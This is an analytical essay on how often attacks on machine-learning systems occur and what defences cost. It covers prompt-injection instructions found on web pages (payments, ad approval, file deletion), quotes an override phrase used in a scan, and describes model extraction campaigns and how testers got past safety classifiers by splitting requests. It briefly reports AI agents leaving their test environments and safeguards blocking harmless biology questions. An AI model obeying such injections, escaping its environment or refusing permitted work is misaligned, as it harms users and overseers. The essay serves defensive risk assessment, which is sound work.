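HiddenLayer and HackerOne gain when customers believe attacks are common, and HiddenLayer's announcements end with descriptions of its products. This gives the companies little reason to use a narrow definition, though it doesn't make their numbers false. Figures can also lose context when others repeat them. VentureBeat repeats Gartner's 30% forecast for 2022 without the date, in an article that cites a US intelligence assessment from 2024.

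Many companies would struggle to answer any of these questions accurately. In HiddenLayer's 2026 edition, 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI breach. The security company SandboxAQ surveyed more than 100 security leaders and found that only 28% of organisations had fully assessed the security of their AI, according to BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025).

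Better detection can also make a company look less secure. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* describes a 2026 survey by FusionAuth, which sells login software, in which the organisations that felt most prepared reported the most incidents. The company called this "counterintuitive". Overconfidence could explain it, but well-prepared organisations may also notice more of the attacks that everyone suffers. Grosse and colleagues likewise found in 2022 that respondents who had seen a circumvention worked for organisations with more protective measures. They suggest that the experience led to the measures, but a company with a team that investigates incidents would also find more incidents.

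To do a break-even calculation, a defender needs to know the share of inputs that are attacks. Even an accurate vendor survey would give only the share of companies with at least one breach. A payment company that suffered one successful attack among 100 million payments would count as breached for the year.

### What public catalogues contain

The two best-known public records are MITRE's ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. Both leave out attacks that nobody has made public, so an empty search result has the weaknesses described above. ATLAS also includes testers' exercises, which make the threat look better documented than it is. These errors do not cancel out, because recording exercises does not reveal the real attacks that are missing.

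Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. Six were the work of academics or of outsiders who reported the weakness to the company. The reviewers chose the cases by hand, so the proportion may not hold for ATLAS as a whole.

Whether a search finds recorded attacks also depends on which sources it covers. Raff and colleagues note that a 2022 survey of research on poisoning identified no real-life example, and that a 2021 survey of attacks on recommender systems documented none in the wild. In 2023, Mink and colleagues named two cases of poisoning by real attackers, Tay and an attack that made the malware-checking service VirusTotal label harmless files as malware. Their third example of a real attack is evasion of face recognition at the Chinese financial company Ant Group. They add that reports may understate the true number because these attacks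 are hard to detect.

A defender can therefore use a catalogue to learn how particular attacks worked and who carried them out, but the number of entries is a poor guide to how often attacks happen. To estimate that, the defender has to look at its own system.

### Auditing a random sample

A company can make silence informative by checking a random sample of its model's inputs, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If a share *p* of all inputs are attacks, the chance that a sample of *n* inputs contains none is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

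*p* = 3/*n*

If the auditor finds no attack in *n* inputs, the company can say with 95% confidence that the attack rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In the previous section's example, the payment company's robust model broke even at an attack rate of one in 1,800. Finding no attacks in about 5,400 payments would rule out a rate that high with the same confidence. At a minute per payment, the audit would take one person 90 hours and cost much less than training a robust model.

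The audit also gives the company a known value of *d*. If attacks were occurring at the break-even rate or above, the sample would contain at least one about 95% of the time. A team that initially thought such a rate was 30% likely should lower that estimate to about 2% if the audit finds no attacks, whereas an empty public record might have left it at 28%.

All this assumes that the auditor recognises every attack. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, and the company needs 10,800 clean payments to rule out the same rate. The company can measure how many attacks the auditor catches by secretly adding known attacks to the sample. If the auditor catches 80 of 100 planted attacks, a clean sample of 5,400 real payments rules out rates above about one in 1,440. This correction works only for attacks that resemble the planted ones. An attack the testers have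 never thought of could still get past both the model and the auditor.

The auditor only has to know whether someone manipulated an input in a way that the proposed defence would stop, not how the attacker produced it. This avoids much of the forensic problem with gradients. A payment can look normal until the cardholder complains, so the auditor may need to wait a few weeks before checking it.

The sample has to come from all inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues examined only phishing pages that had made the detector uncertain, so their sample would not be suitable. The result also applies only to the period the sample covers. An audit of February's payments can't detect a trick that fraudsters discover in March, so the company has to repeat the audit from time to time.

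### Why audits fail for rare catastrophes

The required sample size grows quickly as the break-even rate falls. A rate of one in 180,000 can justify a defence if a successful attack would cause extremely large losses. At that rate, the auditor would need 540,000 clean inputs. Checking them at a minute each would take 9,000 hours, or about five years for one person.

Ruling out biological misuse by checking chatbot requests is impractical. Suppose one request in 100 million comes from somebody who could use the answer to build a weapon. Ruling out that rate would take 300 million requests with no such case among them, and software would have to check them. The software could miss a dangerous request, because a careful attacker might split it into many questions that each look like a student's homework.

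Counting years instead of requests doesn't help. The rule of three also applies to time, so *T* years without an attack rule out an average of more than 3/*T* attacks a year. Four years without a catastrophe would rule out only a rate above three every four years. The safeguard classifier in the previous section broke even if one attack would otherwise succeed every 25,000 years. Showing that the true rate was lower would take 75,000 years without a successful attack.

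Unlike hidden evasion, a mass-casualty attack would almost certainly come to light, although investigators might not learn that a chatbot had helped. But even if the threat is real, attacks may be so rare that nobody should expect to have seen one yet. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model creates a danger of one attack per century on average. If it does, the chance of seeing an attack within four years is only about 4%, so *d* is at most 0.04. Four years without a recorded attack would therefore lower the developer's estimate from 30% to about 29%.

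The developer also can't assume that the danger stays the same. A new model may give useful help where the old one failed, so four years without a recorded attack involving weaker models are little evidence about the first year with a stronger one. An estimate of this kind of threat has to rest mainly on other evidence, such as the new model's abilities in tests and the obstacles an attacker would still face.

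## How often attacks shown by researchers have later appeared in use

Defenders can also assess a threat by checking whether attackers went on to use the methods researchers demonstrated earlier. Researchers have been breaking machine-learning systems for about twenty years, long enough for attackers to have picked up some of their methods. The larger the share attackers have adopted, the more reason defenders have to act on a new demonstration rather than wait.

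The record is mixed. The table lists evasion twice because attackers have fooled filters with simple changes for decades, but adversarial examples computed from a model have hardly appeared outside research.

| Type of attack | First demonstration | First reported use | Scale on record | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple evasion | By 2005, on spam filters | Decades ago, by spammers and phishers | More than 80,000 attempts on one face check in six months | $77 million in one tax fraud |
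| Computed adversarial examples | By 2014, on image classifiers | Few or no confirmed cases | None | None |
| Poisoning | 2008, on a spam filter | 2016, on Microsoft's Tay | Single incidents | Embarrassment for Microsoft, no figure |
| Model extraction | 2016, on commercial prediction services | 2024, on OpenAI's models (alleged) | 28.8 million exchanges in one alleged campaign | No published figure |
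| Indirect prompt injection | 2023, on chatbots that read web pages | October 2024 or earlier | 12,075 instances among 1.2 billion web addresses | No identified victim in the web studies |

By these dates, about eight years passed between demonstration and first reported use for poisoning and model extraction, and at most two for indirect prompt injection. These gaps are approximate because an attack may happen long before anyone reports it. Attackers also rarely copy a demonstration exactly; the people who corrupted Tay, for example, did so by talking to it.

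### Hidden instructions on web pages

Indirect prompt injection is the best-measured case, because anyone can search public web pages for instructions addressed to an AI system. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed count, based on a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked them in groups of similar matches. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

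The study's headline figure of 15,300 instances is higher because it includes instances the researchers found through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet. The researchers searched these services specifically for injections, so the results can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

The researchers also sorted the instances by purpose. One instance can have several purposes, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

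| Apparent purpose | Instances | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the system's instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but most of it consists of requests for junk output, such as a list of random numbers. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 81% of all injections themselves, and the usual targets were programs that collect web content. A newspaper that requests random numbers from such a program may only want to protect its articles. The 220 instances in comments and other user contributions most resemble the textbook attack, in which an outsider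 plants instructions on somebody else's site.

The promotional instructions are better candidates for documented attacks, as are the 13 attempts at data theft and the 157 instances with commands that could do damage, such as deleting a database. Even some of these may be jokes, since a line telling an AI system to delete its files could come from a saboteur or from a programmer playing a prank on a personal website.

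Google also searched Common Crawl, with a different filter. Its researchers looked for typical phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each suspicious text, and then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, requests to add useful context to a summary, attempts to win recommendations for a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. One page lured AI readers to a second page that never finished loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete files, and the researchers thought most of these were experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

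Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Because Google used the same method each time, this is better evidence of a trend than two unrelated surveys. But Google did not publish the number of cases, so the increase could be 16 pages or 16,000. Google found few of the more advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

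The third set of observations comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The team describes twelve cases in detail. One page contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another to buy running shoes, and a third to print the word "cabbage" five million times. In December 2025 the team reported what it believes was the first real-world attempt to get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer. The page, which sold "military glasses" at a fake discount, contained 24 injected instructions for the reviewer to approve it.

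Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponising the method, but its evidence is mainly about their intent. It grades severity by the harm an instruction would do if it worked, and it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack defeating a deployed advertisement checker. Its percentages also need careful reading. Data destruction makes up 14.2% of the intents it recorded, whereas destructive commands were about 1% of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. The two samples differ, and Unit 42 does not give the size of its own. The share for attempts to get past content moderation is 9.5% in its text but 5.5% in its chart.

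Some attackers seem to share tools. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security firm Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Neither they nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates covered 95% of instances, but website owners copying a popular defence from each other would produce the same pattern.

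### From attempts to successes

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether these instructions work by drawing 100 different ones from their collection and asking 13 language models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model saw every page in four formats, from plain text to the server's full response, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

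The highest compliance rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows an instruction was hidden, so the instruction reaches the model as an ordinary sentence. Closed commercial models complied in 5 of 800 trials. Some of the apparent resistance was accidental, because long web formats exceeded what some models could process and they failed before producing a summary. In six trials, a model identified the injection as malicious but still followed it.

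These trials measure whether a model obeys instructions on a page, which is only part of the danger to users. A model that switched to German because a page told it to counted as a successful attack, although the switch would do little harm. The models could only write summaries, whereas an agent with access to a user's email or bank account could do far more harm by obeying once, though its other safeguards might stop it. None of the three web studies identifies anyone who lost money or data.

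The figures still allow a rough break-even calculation. Suppose a company runs an agent that reads web pages, and a defence would stop every injection that now works but lower the agent's accuracy by five percentage points. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection and 8% of injections work, the defence is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least about 78,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. An unauthorised payment of $5,000 would meet that threshold if an ordinary error, such as a bad summary, costs the user five cents, because the payment costs 100,000 times as much. A defence that lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point would be worthwhile if an attack did at least about 1,550 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

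Most of the injections in this calculation are harmless, which makes the defence look better than it is. Agents do not visit pages at random, and an attacker can try to raise the rate by drawing them to his own page.

The study also helps date the first attempts, because Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from about October 2024, 66% already contained an injection, as did 77% of those with a copy from April 2025 and 93% of those with a copy from July 2025. The figures show that thousands of injections were online within two years of the first demonstrations. They do not show how fast the number grew, because the sample included only pages that had injections in October 2025 and so left out pages whose owners had removed one earlier.

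### Copying models through their answers

In 2025, Raff and colleagues called model theft "problematically unrealistic." They reasoned that someone able to steal a model would usually find it easier to build one. Within months, two of the largest AI developers reported that rivals were copying their models.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) describes frequent extraction attempts by private companies and researchers around the world. In one campaign, somebody sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts meant to make it reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The range of questions suggested that the sender wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. Google reports that its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. Google did not name anyone involved.

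In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it believes the developers got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

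The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not stand out on a service with many heavy users. Anthropic says it found the campaigns through patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of similar prompts about the same narrow skill. Grosse and colleagues had found that academic attacks often need more queries than real systems allow, but a limit on each account gives little protection if the attacker can obtain thousands of accounts.

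In June 2026 Anthropic made a further accusation, telling US senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts since April, as Eastland reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. Anthropic later accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 of its customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as its own, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, which relays a Bloomberg article. This would have helped Moonshot satisfy its customers and given it answers it could use for training.

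### How strong the evidence for extraction is

Anthropic and Google both compete with the companies that might copy them. Anthropic also campaigns for US limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and it argues in the same post that the attacks strengthen the case for those limits. Anthropic explains how it identified each developer, for instance by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but the post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

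The three developers had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations, and Alibaba declined to comment on the June ones. The Chinese government responded in July, after the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3. A foreign ministry spokesman credited China's progress to "self-reliance", as Gokce (2026) reported in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked any actual evidence. It also claimed, without giving evidence, that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

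Some researchers outside government were also sceptical of the US accusation against Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some highlighted the model's technical innovations. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research, in which a significant share of Kimi K3's answers identified the model as Claude. This fits the accusation but is weak evidence of a covert campaign, because the web contains many published conversations with Claude, and a model trained on enough of them could learn to call itself Claude.

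The dispute is partly about whether this kind of copying is an attack. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that US companies have recast as theft. Anthropic objects to fake accounts and broken terms of service. A defender can decide whether to invest in protection without settling the legal question, because the developer's loss is the same however the courts classify the copying.

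Large-scale extraction attempts are probably happening, since two developers with separate records describe them and the Chinese ministry treats distillation as common in both countries. The evidence is weaker on who was responsible for particular campaigns, and weaker still on how much they gained. Nobody has published an estimate of how much worse Kimi K3 or any other model would be without Claude's answers. Google says extraction does not usually put ordinary users at risk. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep its safeguards against misuse, but this is a prediction about later harm.

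### Why the forecast about model theft failed

Raff and colleagues treated building a model and stealing one as alternatives, but for the developers Anthropic accuses, the two go together. Such a company already has engineers, chips and a model of its own, and uses another model's answers to train it. Anthropic says that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. Stealing saves the company part of the cost of building, so it can be worthwhile even if it is no easier than building from scratch.

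The targets had also changed, and each query now revealed more. A model that screens payments returns only a decision and perhaps a score, while a language model can return pages of text. Some of the prompts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Each reply was a ready-made example for training another model to reason, one of the most valuable skills a language model has.

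Timing also played a part. The preprint with Raff and colleagues' case studies dates from June 2023, when commercial language models were still new. Just Security writes that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. By the time the review came out in 2025, the attack it described as unrealistic had probably begun. One of the review's eight cases already involved a large company accused of learning from a rival's output, when Google said Microsoft had copied its search results for Bing.

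Raff and colleagues' advice on defences has held up better than the forecast. They argued that companies should deal with model stealing in ways other than making the model robust, and Anthropic has done so by monitoring traffic for suspicious patterns, checking new accounts more strictly and sharing information with other developers. Differential privacy, another technique they suggest, would probably help less here, because it hides facts about individual people in the training data, while a rival wants to copy general skills such as programming.

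All the named targets are leading AI developers. Google advises companies with specialised models, for example in finance, to watch for extraction, but describes no case involving one. The forecast was about an average company, and it may still be right for a bank with a fraud detector.

### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion has the longest record of real use, and nearly all of it is simple. The wigs, stolen photographs and blurred logos described earlier required no calculation. Criminals still seem to succeed without computed adversarial examples, which became a major research subject more than a decade ago.

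The fraudulent advertisement that Unit 42 reported shows simple, older evasion methods being used against language models. Its author inserted invisible characters into words and replaced Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, much as spammers write "fr3e m0ney", and repeated the instruction to approve the page in several languages. Across the telemetry, 85.2% of the methods for getting past a model's safeguards were social engineering, such as pretending to be an administrator. Researchers can compute strings of characters that push a language model towards a chosen answer, but a scammer has little reason to learn how while a plain sentence such as "this advertisement has already passed review" still works.

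Fewer poisoning attacks have been documented. The main cases are still Tay and the VirusTotal campaign. A possible third, in which data labellers reportedly sabotaged their own work, has not been verified. In all three, the attackers already had permission to supply data, so they did not have to break in. Tay's users could also see within hours whether their efforts were working.

Someone who wants to poison a large language model through the web has no such feedback. He does not know whether the developer will collect his pages, whether a filter will remove them or when the next model will appear. Khodayari and colleagues' data suggest that poisoning could also happen less deliberately. If a company uses a language model to collect web pages and the model follows a hidden request for random numbers, those numbers could end up in a training set, even if the site owner did not care how the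 data would be used.

### How much past cases can tell a defender

Four of the five attack types in the first table later appeared in use, but that share can't be generalized to all demonstrated attacks because the table lists famous types, some of which became famous because attackers used them. A fair estimate would start with every attack that researchers demonstrated in a given year, say 2016, and search for each of them ten years later. The search would probably find no recorded use of most of the thousands of published attacks.

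The answer also depends on how broadly one defines an attack. Attackers adopted evasion as a general category long ago, but there is no documented criminal use of some specific techniques, such as Sharif's printed eyeglass frames. A security team is usually choosing a defence against a particular technique, so the broad success of evasion should worry it less than the table suggests. A team choosing a general measure, such as asking a person to confirm every payment an AI agent makes, can give the broad category more weight.

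Average delays are misleading for a similar reason. Suppose researchers demonstrated ten attacks in 2016, and by 2026 attackers had used three of them, after two, five and eight years. The average delay for those three is five years. The other seven have gone unused for ten years and may never be used, so the median delay for all ten is at least ten years. People who average only the attacks already used will therefore underestimate how long the others may take.

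The list of types can also change. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published reports on AI agents that had left their test environments. Until then, people had discussed this danger mostly as a hypothesis.

### Value, price and the easier alternative

Google says prompt injections have been unsophisticated so far because they used to be difficult and an AI system that obeyed one often could not do anything useful for the attacker. Google expects more attacks because AI systems can now do more and attackers are using AI to automate their work. By this reasoning, attackers would adopt a method once it is easy enough and the target is valuable enough.

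Model extraction fits this explanation well. The method was public from 2016, but few models were worth copying until language models became expensive to build and useful to many customers. By then, distillation was a standard technique and resellers offered bulk access to the models.

Prompt injection fits this pattern less well. Writing a hidden sentence has always been easy, so the change must have come from the value of the target. That would explain why pranks and attempts to deter web crawlers are common while theft is rare, since theft requires a model that can reach money or secrets, not just read the page. If so, theft should also increase as more people let agents make payments. The 32% rise is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because it covers only three months and the counts are unpublished.

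Valuable targets and available tools have not been enough to make attackers adopt computed adversarial examples. Spam filters, malware detectors and face checks have been worth attacking for years, and anyone can download software that computes the examples. Evidence from phishing pages and fraud suggests that attackers have held back because easier methods still work. If a company blocks stolen photographs and deepfakes, printed adversarial patterns might become attractive for the first time.

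Poisoning is the hardest case for this explanation to account for. Language models are now very valuable and publishing a web page is cheap, yet the best-known poisoning incidents involve a chatbot from 2016 and a malware database. The lack of feedback may make the attack less attractive than its low cost suggests. It may also be happening undetected, which is plausible for an attack on private training data. The explanation gives no way to tell which is true.

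An explanation based on the target's value and the method's expense could be made to fit any outcome. If an attack appears, one can always say that the target had become valuable, and if it doesn't, that the method was still too expensive. The explanation is useful to a defender only if it can be used to forecast whether an attack will appear.

### Forecasts that came too early and too late

Of two earlier forecasts, one seems to have overestimated these attacks and the other to have underestimated them. Gartner expected poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial examples to feature in 30% of AI cyberattacks through 2022. A search of incident reports that year found few signs of them, although it did not measure their share of AI cyberattacks. Raff and colleagues dismissed model theft at about the time it was becoming a serious business problem. Gartner was right that companies would copy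 models, but a firm that bought protection on its advice in 2020 would have paid for several years before the first reported campaigns. A firm that relied on Raff and colleagues would have had no protection when those campaigns began.

Both forecasts grouped together threats that later developed differently. Gartner gave a single percentage covering three types of attack, although their costs and rewards have little in common. Raff and colleagues gave a single rating to the theft of any average company's model, while a few models were becoming far more valuable.

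Google's current forecast is more specific about the attack but less specific about the date. Google expects the scale and sophistication of prompt injection on the web to grow "in the near future". No observation could prove this wrong, because the forecast sets no deadline. Google could make it testable by publishing its counts and predicting a specific increase, for example that the same scan of the archive for February 2027 will find at least twice as many malicious pages as in February 2026. Companies deciding whether to buy a defence would then know by spring 2027 whether the threat was growing as fast as Google had expected.

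## What a defence costs if the attack does not come

Even if nobody tries the attack, a company that buys a defence pays to build and run it, and pays for every legitimate input the defence gets wrong. For a large service, those mistakes can be the biggest cost. In the earlier example, a robust model that is five percentage points less accurate would misjudge 5 million more of the company's 100 million payments. At $1 per error, that costs $5 million, compared with $1 million for the extra training.

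### Robust training

Some measured losses of accuracy are smaller than the assumed five points, and others are larger. In Google's 2025 tests, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Gmail's file-type model by anywhere from two to more than nine points, and an older model for small photographs had lost about eight. Adversarial training also gave only partial protection. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported that a model trained this way got only 47% of manipulated photographs right.

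Raff and colleagues multiply the computing cost of training by 100 to more than 1,000 for a robust model, a range they took from a 2018 paper. They put the cost of training an ordinary model at up to $100,000, so a robust version of the most expensive model would cost at least $10 million. A company that retrains every quarter would pay that four times a year. The 2026 draft *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* also calls adversarial training expensive, but it gives no training times for its adversarially trained networks.

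On ordinary traffic, the small network that the draft offers as an alternative was 99.94% accurate, while the largest network using the same 30 features was 100% accurate after rounding. The small network therefore makes about six more errors in every 10,000 connections, or 6,000 more a day for a company that inspects 10 million connections daily.

### Safeguard classifiers

A safeguard classifier leaves the main model unchanged, so its main measurable drawbacks are the harmless requests it refuses and the computing power it uses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported both for a system built at Anthropic, in which one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The system raised the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

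The paper's best-known result comes from an early prototype, on which testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a general way around it. That prototype refused substantially more requests than the later version, which the researchers tested only with automated attacks. They therefore did not show that a single system could be that strong while refusing so few requests.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation needed by checking traffic in two steps. A detector reads internal calculations that the main model already performs, so it adds very little computation, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The detector never refuses a request on its own, so it can be set to pass requests on even when the evidence of harm is weak. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of requests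 for refusal, fewer than one in 100 of those checked twice.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two-step check with separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
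| Two-step check with the internal detector | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The newest system would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the older classifiers still added 23.7%. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its model would then pay about $8 million for the newest system, instead of $237 million for the older classifiers.

The refusal rate improved less. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they measured a system of the older type themselves, its rate was only 0.073%. The newest system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate versions.

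An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. If one request in 100 concerned biology and all the refusals fell on those requests, an average rate of 0.05% would mean that one biology request in 20 was refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that their internal detector flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

The burden of a defence can fall mainly on one field. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), some users reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

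In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a revised classifier had cut biology-related diversions by about 85%. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the same percentage to a narrower group, harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Users cannot tell from either percentage how many harmless questions the classifier still blocks. The September announcement also said programmers would see about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because Anthropic had changed its rules to let the model look for software vulnerabilities.

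The same announcement compares one model under two sets of safeguards. Anthropic sells it as Fable 5.1 with general safeguards and as Mythos 5.1 with looser ones for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. When the safeguards were triggered, a weaker model usually finished the task. This is only one test, but it suggests that safeguards can noticeably reduce how well a model performs for customers.

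### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one payment in 1,800 is an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks but flags 1% of honest payments. Of 180,000 payments, 100 are attacks, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags 1,799 of the 179,900 honest payments, so only 99 of its 1,898 alarms, or about 5%, are real.

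If *p* is the attack rate, *s* the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* the share of honest inputs that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

*ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)*

For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only about one honest payment in 1,800.

Most of the work of checking alarms remains even if nobody attacks. On 100 million payments, the filter would raise about 1.05 million alarms, and about 1 million of them would occur even if every customer were honest. At a minute per alarm, checking them would keep nine or ten people busy for a year.

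A much smaller share of alarms are real for a classifier against biological misuse. Suppose one request in 100 million is dangerous, and the classifier catches it while refusing 0.05% of all requests. It would refuse about 50,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That may still be justified if the dangerous request could lead to a catastrophe. But a refusal by itself would be almost no evidence against the user, so if a developer closed accounts after one alarm, almost everyone it punished would be innocent.

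A second check can remove most false alarms if it is as accurate as the first and the two make unrelated mistakes. Of the 180,000 payments, 18 honest ones and 98 attacks would then fail both checks, so about 84% of the remaining alarms would be real. If the two checks made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that their internal detector and separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, but they measured this on attack attempts, not honest requests.

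### Researchers, privacy and staff time

Professional biologists still bear much of the burden of Fable's safeguards. Even after the August revision, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to a weaker model, and Anthropic accepts that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research. It is building an access programme for vetted scientists, but in September only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Virologists outside those organisations lose the model's help even if nobody tries to misuse it.

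A developer may never learn whether it blocked the right people. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 although it could not tell whether they meant harm. They had hidden their location and the purpose of their work, so the company had more evidence than their questions alone. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic also restricted suspicious accounts to weaker models. Leong's headline overstates the evidence, because scientists use the same methods to develop vaccines.

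Monitoring burdens everyone else too. A classifier has to process every conversation, and investigators need stored conversations to follow up an alarm. Anthropic says customers have given it feedback about data retention. It worked with more than 100 customers to develop a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and by default leaves any human review to the customer. This protects privacy better but adds work for the customer's staff.

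For a short time Anthropic also used some safeguards that Fable's users could not see. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic then called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. When a hidden safeguard makes an answer worse, users do not know to look for a better one elsewhere.

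The staff time that a defence takes from other work is harder to document, since nobody records the server check that an engineer had no time to do. One case that Raff and colleagues reviewed at least shows which work should come first. A face-recognition firm exposed its training data and code. Checking the server could have prevented the leak, while a robust model would have been a second line of defence. Nothing in the case suggests that work on AI defences had distracted the company's engineers.

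### Defences that later fail

A company that trusts an ineffective defence pays for it and may also take risks it would otherwise have avoided. In 2018, researchers broke six defences completely and a seventh partly, and all seven had passed review at a leading conference.

Some of the broken defences cleaned up an image before the model classified it, using a step whose gradients an attacker could not calculate. The researchers ran this step as usual, but treated it as if it did nothing when they calculated how to change the image. This approximation was good enough because a cleaned image is almost the same as the original. Four of the seven broken defences fell to 0% accuracy when tested on their own.

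*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also lists warning signs that a buyer can look for in a supplier's test results. An attacker who knows the model should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and an attacker who can change the input without limit should always succeed. If the results show otherwise, the test attacks were probably too weak.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the development of defences has stalled and that adversarial training remains the simplest method that measurably helps. They say this is partly because reviewers expect a defence to protect an isolated model against an attacker with unrestricted access, and so tend to reject partial defences that could be useful inside a larger system.

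Safeguard classifiers have also failed. After the encouraging results of 2025, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older type of system by splitting up their requests or disguising the model's answers. Four of the weaknesses could be exploited on all eight test questions. The tricks also made the model less capable. Its accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one trick and to 32% with another. A classifier may therefore reduce the help an attacker gets from the model even when he gets past it.

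Testers of the newest system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four. If the attempts were independent, they would still have had a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Experts outside the paid testing programme also found general ways around the two-step system with separate classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

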